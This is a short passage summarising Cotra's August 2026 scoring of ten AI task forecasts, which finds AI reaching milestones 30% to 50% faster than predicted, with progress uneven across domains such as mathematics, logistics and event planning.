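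In *hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), Cotra scored ten predictions about specific tasks. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. It was well ahead in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics. It had not organised a 100-guest wedding, which Cotra had given about a 20% chance of happening by the end of the year, and it was unclear whether AI could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra notes that the milestones had to be easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.
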